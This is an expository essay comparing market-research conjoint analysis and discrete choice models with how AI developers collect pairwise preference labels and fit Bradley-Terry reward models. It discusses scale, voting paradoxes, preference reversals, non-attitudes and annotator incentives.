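# What market research learned about eliciting preferences through forced choices, and what carries over to AI preference data

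## How forced choices are turned into preference scores

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods for inferring how much people value the features of a product from their judgments of whole products. For example, a respondent picks one of two or three phones that differ in battery, camera and price, then repeats this with other sets, perhaps a dozen times. The analyst works out how much the battery matters from the pattern of picks, without asking directly. Companies have used the method since the 1970s to decide what to build and what to charge, and it has spread to health insurance, toll roads, navy re-enlistment packages and lawsuits.

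AI developers collect similar data. They show a person two answers that a language model gave to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a statistical model to many thousands of these picks. The fitted model can score any answer, including ones nobody has compared, and developers train their systems to produce answers that score high. Both fields rely heavily on forced choices, in which the respondent must pick one of the options shown and cannot decline or call a tie. They also fit nearly the same equation to the results. Market researchers have had fifty years to learn how such choices can misrepresent people's preferences. How much of what they learned applies to AI depends on how each field turns choices into scores.

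### From ranked cards to choices

The word "conjoint" comes from mathematical psychology, where the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement in 1964. The theory addressed an old doubt about whether psychological quantities can be measured at all. Lengths can be added by laying rods end to end, but preferences can't be combined this way. Luce and Tukey proved that an ordering of combinations is enough for measurement if it meets certain consistency conditions. For example, a person who ranks a red four-door car above a blue four-door car must also rank a red two-door above a blue two-door. If this and some stricter conditions hold, each colour and each door option can be assigned a number so that the sums reproduce the ordering.

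Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, saw a use for conjoint measurement that had little to do with its axioms. He and Vithala Rao published the first marketing journal article on the technique in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) recalled hoping it would complement the perceptual maps then in use, from which a manager could diagnose a brand's position but could not easily tell what to change. Luce and Tukey had asked when values add up, but marketers mostly assumed that they do. Orme (2010), in *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis*, counts this among the method's "heroic assumptions" but defends it because the method tends to work well anyway.

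In early studies, respondents sorted perhaps eighteen cards, each describing one product, from best to worst. Researchers soon found that they got better data by asking respondents to rate each card and running an ordinary regression on the ratings. The deck had to stay small, though, and the number of possible products is usually enormous. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a credit-card study with 12 attributes (features that vary between options, such as the annual fee) and 35 levels (the values those features take, such as $20), which make 186,624 possible cards. The researchers selected 64, balanced so that the levels of different attributes were uncorrelated. They showed each respondent only eight and filled the gaps with direct ratings of the separate features. Using so few cards depends on additivity, meaning that each feature adds the same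 value whatever the other features are. If a rebate is worth more on an expensive credit card than on a cheap one, a design this sparse can credit the difference to the wrong feature without the analyst being able to tell.

Choice came in from economics. Daniel McFadden wanted to predict whether commuters would drive or take the bus, and commuters do not rate buses, they get on them or they don't. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, set out a way to estimate values from such all-or-nothing decisions. The work earned McFadden a share of the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics, which Econlib quotes as honouring "theory and methods for analyzing discrete choice". In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth showed how to design surveys around the same idea, and commercial software followed ten years later. By the turn of the century choice-based conjoint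 had overtaken both card ratings and adaptive questionnaires, in which a computer picks each question in light of the earlier answers. A choice task looks like this one, which Orme uses as an illustration:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in | Far East | Europe | USA |
| Drive | Rear-wheel | All-wheel | Front-wheel |
| Doors | Four | Two | Four |
| Price | $16,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |

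Orme's version has a fourth option, to buy none of them and wait. Without that option, the task is a forced choice. Both versions look more like shopping than a stack of cards does, but they are inefficient because the respondent reads twelve facts and makes only one pick, which doesn't show whether the choice was close.

### The logit model, with two phones

To get from picks to numbers the analyst needs some account of why people who face the same options don't always pick the same one. The random utility model provides it. Each option has a utility, meaning its overall value to the chooser. Part of the utility depends on the features the analyst recorded, part is random error, and the person takes whichever option has the highest total. Hess and Train (2017) give the usual notation:

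$$U_{njt} = \beta_n' x_{njt} + \varepsilon_{njt}$$

Here *n* is the person, *j* the option and *t* the question. The list *x* holds the option's features, *β* holds that person's weights on them, and *ε* is everything about the choice that the analyst did not observe, such as an unlisted feature or a lapse of attention. When *x* only marks which levels an option has, each weight in *β* is a part-worth, the estimated contribution of one attribute level to the option's total utility.

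McFadden's logit model adds an assumption about the errors, that they are independent and follow a slightly lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution. The main attraction of this curve is convenience. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, so if *V* stands for the sum of an option's part-worths, the chance that a person picks A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

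Software then searches for the part-worths that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the search gives a better battery a part-worth of 0.8 and subtracts 0.5 for each extra $100 of price. Two phones are alike except that one has the better battery and costs $100 more. Its score is higher by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the formula gives it about a 57% chance of being chosen. If it costs $200 more, its score is lower by 0.2 and the chance falls to about 45%. The two phones are equally likely to be chosen when the price gap is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 hundreds of dollars, so the better battery is worth $160.

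Dividing by the price coefficient is the standard way to turn part-worths into money, but it has a technical weakness that matters when the price coefficient is estimated imprecisely. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) pointed out that any estimate of the coefficient leaves some possibility that the true value is close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give any answer. The correctly calculated standard error of the dollar value is therefore undefined.

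The formula uses only the difference between the two phones' utilities, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Part-worths therefore have no natural zero, and analysts commonly set the least attractive level of each attribute to zero and measure the other levels from it. A battery part-worth of 0.8 means that the battery adds 0.8 more utility than the standard one.

### Scale, and effects in percentage points

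The unit is the trouble. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, reminded marketing researchers that the unit of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the random error. Scale is the name for this: the size of utility differences relative to random error. If the same respondents answer late in the evening while watching television, their choices get noisier and every part-worth shrinks, though they want the battery exactly as much as before. From choices alone the analyst cannot distinguish people who care little from people who care a good deal and answer carelessly. Ratios survive, because the noise shrinks the battery and the price by the same factor. (This assumes that the noise affects all attributes equally, which it may not.)

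Political scientists who run conjoint surveys often skip utilities altogether and report the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one attribute changes level and the others vary at random. For the phones, let a coin decide whether each phone in a pair has the better battery, and another coin whether it costs $100 extra. Averaged over all the pairs that can come up, the better battery raises a phone's chance of winning by 18.5 percentage points. The attraction is that an analyst can get this number by simple counting, with no theory of the errors. It still depends on scale, as multiplying both part-worths by the same factor shows:

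| Part-worths multiplied by | Better phone's lead at $100 more | Share choosing it | AMCE of the battery | Dollar value of the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 54% | 9.8 points | $160 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 57% | 18.5 points | $160 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 65% | 31.0 points | $160 |

An attribute's AMCE also depends on the rest of the design. If the second coin adds $400 to the price instead of $100, the AMCE of the battery drops to about 14 points because price decides more of the pairs, even though people value the battery as much as before. An AMCE therefore measures an attribute's effect on choices within a particular mix of options, and a reader who takes it as the strength of a preference will sometimes be wrong.

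### Testing the scores, and whose scores they are

Analysts usually test part-worths on holdout tasks, which are choices they leave out when fitting the model and then try to predict. With three options in each task, random guessing would get about a third of them right, so a hit rate of 60% would show that the part-worths contain information about the respondent's preferences. It would be weaker evidence of what the respondent would buy in a shop, because the holdout task is also a survey question.

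Forecasting real behaviour is a harder test. In the early 1970s, while the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was being built around San Francisco, McFadden's team surveyed travellers and fitted the logit model to their existing trips. The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. In 1975, with trains running, the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden conceded in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and the number who would keep taking the bus. Because the model was fitted to trips people had really made, its success is better evidence for the equation than for survey questions.

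A 1992 conjoint survey of more than 3,000 people forecast that 49% of drivers would eventually use E-ZPass, the electronic toll system of New York and New Jersey. Seven years later 44% did, and Green and colleagues expected the figure to keep rising past the forecast. That accuracy is impressive for a product nobody had yet used. But Green and Krieger had worked on the study themselves, and a success reported by its own analysts is little evidence of how often such forecasts miss.

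A forecast of total demand can be accurate without describing any individual buyer. The 57% for the better phone might mean that everyone leans slightly toward it, or that half the buyers pick it 90% of the time and the other half 24%. Early choice-based studies could not distinguish these cases. A dozen choices per person were too few to fit a separate model for each respondent, so analysts pooled everyone into one set of part-worths. Pooling also exposed these studies to what transport economists call the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose commuters split evenly between cars and red buses, and the company paints half the buses blue. Commuters should still split evenly between car and bus, but the simple logit model forecasts a third for each of the three options because it treats the errors on the two buses as unrelated.

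In the 1990s, hierarchical Bayesian estimation made individual-level part-worths practical. The method estimates everyone together, then adjusts person by person. A person's estimate stays close to their own answers if those are consistent, even when they differ from the average, but moves toward the group if the answers are too noisy to be informative. Orme credits the method with mostly solving the problems of aggregation, including the red-bus problem. Because it draws on other people's answers, an individual's part-worths are partly a guess based on the group.

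### From a preference label to a reward model

The corresponding procedure in AI is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For example, a language model is given the prompt "Why is the sky blue? My daughter is six." and produces two responses. One is a short comparison with waves at the beach, and the other is four accurate paragraphs on the scattering of light. An annotator, the person who judges the responses, prefers the beach comparison. The resulting preference label records that one response won over another for the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a preference dataset as a long list of triples, each made up of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

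Developers use the list to train a reward model, which scores AI responses. It is usually a language model whose output stage they have replaced with one that produces a single number, read off at the end of the response. A reward model can be small. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), for example, used compact open models from the Qwen and Gemma families to score a tutor's replies to pupils' errors.

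The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. The chance that one item beats another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. With *r* for the score, *x* for the prompt, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ for the preferred and rejected responses:

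$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-)\right)}}$$

Training minimises the average surprise at the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the beach answer currently leads by 0.3, the model gives it a 57% chance of winning, and the loss when the annotator picks it is 0.55. The loss would have been 0.85 had the annotator picked the four paragraphs. Training on each label widens the winner's lead in proportion to the probability the model had given the other outcome, 0.43 here, so labels the model already predicts confidently change it very little.

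The equation for the responses is the same as the equation for the phones, with *r* in place of *V*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the preference formula is a binary logit and that minimising the loss is maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model. The two methods compute the score differently: conjoint analysis uses a weighted sum of listed features, while a reward model uses a neural network. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that if *r* were a weighted sum too, training would reduce to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. That regression is the same as choice-based conjoint with two options.

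The models are alike partly because they share a history. McFadden built on the psychologists L. L. Thurstone and Luce, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places AI preference learning in the same line of work. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by giving each response a random score and making specific assumptions about the scores' distributions, much as McFadden's derivation does for utilities. When annotators rank several responses instead of two, developers can use the Plackett–Luce model, which *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes as a series of choices among the responses still unranked. The logit formula for several options gives the probabilities for each choice.

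The same limits apply to reward models. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute utility. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs (the equivalent of holdout tasks in market research), its calibration and its effect on the system trained with it. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number can summarise them, and that it doesn't matter which annotator did the labelling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists these assumptions and notes that they often fail in practice.

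How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. A phone maker needs the 57% because it wants to estimate market share. Sun and colleagues argue that an AI developer mostly needs scores that put responses in the right order, since that is enough to pick the best one. Any transformation of the scores that preserves the order will therefore do. They tested ordinary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 training runs, and their argument seems right for picking the best response. It is weaker when training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the size of the difference between scores then affects the outcome.

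### How developers collect and use the labels

Little has been published about how preference data is collected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026, Lambert calls collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline and says he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. What follows is based mostly on Lambert's account as a practitioner, and the details probably vary between companies.

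A developer typically hires a data vendor, and the two agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Annotators talk with a model through a special interface and compare two candidate replies, either at every turn or only at the last. The conversation normally continues from the preferred reply. Labels arrive in weekly batches, and a small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. Developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while everyone works out what the instructions mean. They also want labels on responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, so they collect again as the model changes, as Meta did over 14 rounds for Llama 2.

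Many of these questions let annotators indicate the strength of a preference or choose a tie, so they are not strictly forced choices. A common format is a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, so it had no midpoint for a tie. The developers still reduced each answer to a binary label before training the reward model, so weak and strong preferences counted equally in the loss.

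Some preference labels come from sources other than hired annotators. Chat products sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better, and image generators record which of several pictures a user selects. Developers also construct pairs automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one. A language model can also act as the judge instead of a human annotator, which many newer teams prefer because of the cost of human labels. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models is not publicly known.

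The same kind of comparison is also used to evaluate models. On Arena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Bradley–Terry is used here for its original purpose, with language models in place of teams. Sun and colleagues cite a snapshot of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. In training data, by contrast, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses come with only *N*/2 labels. Even the theoretical minimum number of comparisons needed to estimate *N* separate scores grows faster than *N*. A reward model can score these responses only because its network generalizes from other prompts and responses.

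### Where the two procedures part

A conjoint analyst varies battery and price independently, so the part-worth for the battery can be separated from the effect of price. Two responses from a language model differ in length, accuracy, tone and layout at once, and the label records only which one the annotator chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for its confidence. If the accurate responses in a dataset were always the longer ones, more labels of the same kind would not show which quality the annotators had rewarded.

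Responses also have no price to serve as a fixed unit for reward scores. The $160 in the phone example stays the same when respondents get careless, because carelessness shrinks the weights on battery and price by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. A reward score lead of 0.3 means a 57% chance of winning among these annotators, with this much noise in their answers. A narrower lead in the next batch might come from more evenly matched responses or from tired annotators.

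Annotators are also in a different position from survey respondents. Someone who picks a phone in a survey is supposed to report a personal taste, and may be about to buy a phone. An annotator works for pay, often judges on behalf of users with different needs, and follows instructions that can overrule taste. The label therefore mixes what the annotator likes with what the annotator thinks the instructions require. Pooling labels then mixes the judgments of different annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that combining many evaluators "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'"; the single score reflects how the developers sampled people and fitted the model.

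A conjoint respondent answers ten or more questions built from the same attributes, which is enough to make a rough estimate of that person's preferences and check whether their answers are consistent. Reward models can also be fitted to individuals. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. Usually, though, each pair gets one label, and one model is fitted for everybody. When two annotators disagree about similar responses, there is no way to tell from the dataset whether their tastes differ or whether one of them would have answered differently an hour later.

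## Three views of what a forced choice reveals

Suppose an annotator picks the beach comparison over the four paragraphs on light today and reverses the choice tomorrow. What a developer should do about this depends on what the annotator was reporting. *The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

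Most statistical work on choices assumes that respondents already have a preference, though they may misjudge it when they choose. Many psychologists think the preference doesn't exist until the respondent is asked to choose, and that choosing creates it. Economists who study incentives ask whether the respondent has any reason to answer accurately.

### A noisy reading of a stable preference

On the statistical view, people have preferences before anyone asks, and each choice is an imperfect measurement of them. The random error in McFadden's model represents that imperfection. If someone picks A over B in 75% of sittings, the 75% measures how much more they like A and isn't a sign that they contradict themselves. Independent errors average out as choices accumulate. If a response leads by 0.3, as in the earlier beach comparison, about 180 independent picks are enough to put its expected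 win rate two standard errors above one half.

When the plain model fits badly, its defenders extend it. They can give each annotator a separate noise level, let some items be harder than others, and estimate individual tastes with hierarchical methods. They think bad data should be handled by collecting more data and modeling the noise better.

AI preference data has an extra difficulty. Developers usually fit a single set of scores to many people's choices, but a group can have no consistent ranking even when each person's preferences are stable. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce it.

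Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that even with three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) concludes from the same line of work that reward-based alignment is "statistically fragile under general preferences". That may overstate the practical danger, because a cycle among thousands of possible responses needn't involve the good ones. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that one response can beat every other by majority vote even when a cycle exists.

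The standard fit can also contradict a majority preference when there is no cycle. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red collects 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score although three of the five people like blue best. Conjoint analysis restricts the score to a weighted sum of features. With that restriction, the fit can even rank an option above one that every voter prefers to it, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

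Xiao and colleagues proved that reward learning can nevertheless respect majorities, given an assumption about how developers collect labels: each pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, from one annotator. The reason is fairly simple. Fitting adjusts the scores until each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number, so a response with more wins gets a higher score. One that wins all its comparisons comes out on top, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. (Strictly, the score of an unbeaten response grows without limit, but the order is clear.)

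The assumption is realistic, since a second label on every pair would double the cost of annotation. But "majority" here means the majority of the labels on a pair, and with one label that is one person. The theorem therefore guarantees that the scores agree with the labels, but not that the labels agree with most people. Suppose that for each pair of colours, one of the five people above is drawn at random to judge it. Blue wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, red wins both of its own 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle.

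Xiao and colleagues themselves call the property "largely incidental", a side effect of what labels cost. They recommend training on the majority vote when several annotators judge the same pair. In the colour example this puts blue first, with two wins out of two. Majority voting also treats a 3–2 split exactly like a 5–0 one, so the training data omits the size of the minority.

### Preferences that people build while answering

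The voting results all assume that each annotator had a preference to report. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had reasons to doubt this. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

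In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work they saw the bets again, one at a time. They now had to imagine owning a ticket to play the bet and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Over the six pairs that the paper reports, the answers came out like this:

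| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later priced the long shot higher about five times out of six. They rarely did the opposite, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain this. In their model, each person had one true preference, some chance of making a mistake when choosing and a separate chance of making one when pricing. No values of the model's three parameters fit the table. The closest fit would require the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other. A model in which pricing errors were more likely in one direction might fit better, but those errors would then be a systematic effect of the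 question.

Their own explanation is that people calculate differently for the two questions. When choosing, they compare the odds and losses of one bet directly with those of the other. When pricing, they need a dollar figure, so they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The size of the possible loss affected which bet people chose but not how they priced the bets, and the size of the prize affected prices but not choices.

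The third experiment used real money. Fourteen men, each tested alone, made every choice between bets and priced every bet three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the final round. A roulette wheel then produced an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the man's stated price, he sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, he played it. Under this rule, he did best by stating exactly what the bet was worth to him. Eleven of the 14 still reversed in the predicted direction at least some of the time.

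An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how consistent a preference reversal can be. One student was offered 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, or 11 in 36 of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. He chose the safe bet all three times and always priced it at 400 points, but he priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the same trades could then be repeated. When the experimenters explained this cycle to participants who wouldn't revise their answers, three changed them and two still refused.

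The student matters for AI labels because he answered each question so consistently. A developer who repeated either question would have found a firm preference, but the two preferences would have been opposites. Consistent answers to a repeated question therefore can't establish that a preference exists independently of how someone asks about it.

Many economists hoped preference reversals were an artifact. Slovic recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them. The reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

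Pricing caused most of the reversals, but forced choice biases answers too. When researchers asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who must choose look for a reason they can defend, and the most important attribute gives them one. An annotator who has to pick a response may likewise decide on accuracy alone, though careful weighing would have counted clarity too.

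Even so, people do not answer at random. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe an "adaptive decision maker" who changes strategy to suit the task. Someone comparing two phones may weigh every feature. Faced with ten phones and a deadline, the same person may rule out those over $600 and pick the one with the best camera from the rest. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison popular in the field, that preferences are "more like the product of architecture than of archaeology". Slovic concludes from this view that if a survey helps to build a preference, its designers should take responsibility for building it well, by leading people through the considerations instead of pretending to uncover an answer.

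Some answers reflect little or no opinion. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, the answers varied almost as if people were responding at random. Converse later called these non-attitudes, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. He tested a model in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else picks a side at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the government's role in electric power and housing.

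*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* examines the same interviews and rejects the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes. It takes the noisy-reading view, arguing that people with real attitudes can give different answers over time. Two inconsistent answers from one person can't settle which view is right.

### Sorting annotators' answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, bring the dispute to AI training. They want developers to ask whether labels contain preferences before asking how to combine them, and they sort annotators' answers into four types:

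| Type | What happened | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but the task required an answer | Wild swings on content that gives no reason for them, such as a routine greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator built a judgment from whatever stood out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
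| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the task, or the question failed | Illogical answers, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator had a real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Answers that hold across time and wording | Train on it, and keep real disagreements visible |

They expect annotators to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry more about value judgments, such as whether a neutral reply to a question about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive.

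To tell the types apart, a developer needs more than one answer from the same person, collected at another time, in another wording or with the options in the other order. Even repeated answers won't reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because both can be perfectly consistent. In Ghafouri and colleagues' formal model, people with a real preference agree with themselves almost every time. A random utility modeller would object that someone who prefers A 75% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. For a 57% preference the figure is 51%, almost the same as for someone answering at random.

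Repeating a forced choice can't by itself distinguish a slight preference from none. Ghafouri and colleagues also ask whether an item, based on its content, offers any plausible basis for a preference. That seems sensible for greetings, but it makes the classification depend partly on the opinion of whoever sorts the items.

They also answer objections from defenders of current practice. One is that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for annotators and items, could account for all of this. They agree that such models are available but think using them would blur the useful distinction between empty answers, which should be discarded, and answers that depend on the wording, which are still informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

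They also found that, in a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Symmetric noise around a shared value doesn't easily explain this pattern. But the results don't show that the consistent annotators were right, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

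Another reply is that the current methods work and that errors average out over enough labels. That is true of random errors, but not of a reaction to wording that labelers share. But Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they don't know how common such reactions are in real training data, or whether filtering them out would improve a reward model. Existing labels may still be good enough for many purposes.

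They report that annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that inconsistency varied with wording and content. They offer this as evidence against the simpler explanation that annotators were inattentive, a problem better screening would fix. I would count this as decent evidence if attention were a fixed trait, but a person who passes a check early in a session may have stopped concentrating an hour later. They acknowledge that full testing would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items, but they leave open how small it can be.

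Some practitioners accept much of the criticism. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists the axioms that justify summarising preferences in a single utility function and says essentially none of them hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labeling and depend on context.

### When truthful answers pay

Experimental economists distrust survey answers for a different reason. A person who won't have to pay for the phone loses nothing by claiming to want the expensive one. When they can, these researchers make the choice real, for example by giving participants one of the products they picked. Richard Carson and Theodore Groves worked out what answers to expect when the choice can't be made real.

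In the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), they and Mark Machina call a question consequential if respondents think their answers might influence a decision and care how it turns out. If either condition fails, every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory doesn't predict which one they will give. People with nothing at stake might still tell the truth, but the three economists reject the assumption that they will, because the theory gives no grounds for it. For the same reason, they see no point in explaining odd answers to inconsequential questions, among which they include many laboratory exercises with undergraduates.

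Giving answers consequences doesn't guarantee honesty either. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) use standard economic theory to predict how rational people would answer different kinds of question. Suppose a town asks residents whether to build a water plant that would add $250 to every household's taxes, and more votes in favour make the plant more likely. Residents then do best to vote honestly on whether they want the plant at that price, whatever their neighbours do, because a dishonest vote can only make the outcome they prefer less likely.

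Suppose a company asks people whether they would buy a new phone. They have a reason to exaggerate, because saying yes makes the phone more likely to reach the shops and they can decide later whether to pay for it. People exaggerate in the same way when a charity asks whether they would donate, but they may later leave the giving to others. If they do, the survey overstates what the cause is worth to them and their donations understate it.

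A third option gives people a different reason to answer untruthfully. A resident who likes plan C best, but expects it to lose, may vote for the status quo to keep out plan B. Conjoint tasks with three products have this weakness in principle, but comparisons of two AI responses avoid it. A series of two-option questions can also reward truthful answers under some conditions. The field experiment in *Truth in Consequentiality* suggests that people answer truthfully if they believe they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

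Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions: Commentary and Extensions*, point to a Rhode Island water project that came close to the ideal case. The project had the support of 48% of respondents at $250 in a survey that fed into the policy decision, and 46% of voters in the binding referendum. One vote is weak evidence, but they report that the few other direct comparisons agree. Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, ran a field experiment on voting for a public good and also got results consistent with the theory.

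On these grounds Carson and Groves attack the idea of hypothetical bias, the difference between what people choose when their choice has no consequences and what they choose when it does. Most experiments on this bias compare a real choice with an inconsequential question, and Carson and Groves consider such tests "completely useless" for judging consequential surveys. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues review the evidence in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* and call the role of the bias "undeniable". The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Carson and Groves agree that surveys tend to overpredict purchases of new products, but they attribute this to the incentive to say yes.

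The student with the roulette wheel is harder for them to explain, because his choices were still inconsistent with his prices even though real stakes gave him a reason to be truthful.

Annotators' answers have consequences, though perhaps not the ones a developer would want. One label among hundreds of thousands hardly affects the finished model, which the annotator may never use. The annotator probably cares more about whether the vendor accepts the work. By Carson and Groves's reasoning, the annotator's best answer is then the one a checker would approve. This incentive suits a developer who wants annotators to apply the instructions, but it makes the answers a poor guide to what annotators themselves prefer.

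### Treating label collection as a survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that labeling looks much like filling in a web survey, and that survey researchers have spent decades studying how people do that. Their case doesn't depend on settling the arguments above. Answering involves understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgment and fitting it to the available options. An annotator comparing the two answers about the sky could misread what "better" means, forget that the child is six, give up halfway through the four paragraphs, or find that no button matches their judgment. Many people satisfice, meaning they use a mental shortcut to reach an acceptable answer instead of weighing the options.

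The paper's clearest evidence that the lessons transfer comes from an experiment on tweets. Annotators who judged hate speech and offensive language on two separate screens flagged more of both than annotators who judged them on one screen. Models trained on the separate-screen labels also performed better on several metrics. The paper presents much of the rest of its case as hypotheses, and classifying a tweet is a different task from comparing two long answers.

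Most of the recommendations are cheap to carry out. Developers could interview a few annotators about how they understand the instructions, run a pilot, randomise the order of items, record the time spent on each screen and ask people who rush to slow down. But randomising conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next item based on how much it would improve the model. Eckman and colleagues note that such algorithms don't account for what the annotator has just seen, which may affect the next judgment.

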